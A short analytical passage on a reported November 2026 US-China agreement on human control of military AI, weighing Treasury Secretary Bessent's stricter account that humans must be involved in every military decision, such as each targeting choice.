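The agreement may be stricter as the American side describes it. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. If choosing each target counts as a military decision, an officer would have to take part in every choice, and a recall button alone would not satisfy the agreement. Neither government put Bessent's version into a written statement after the talks.
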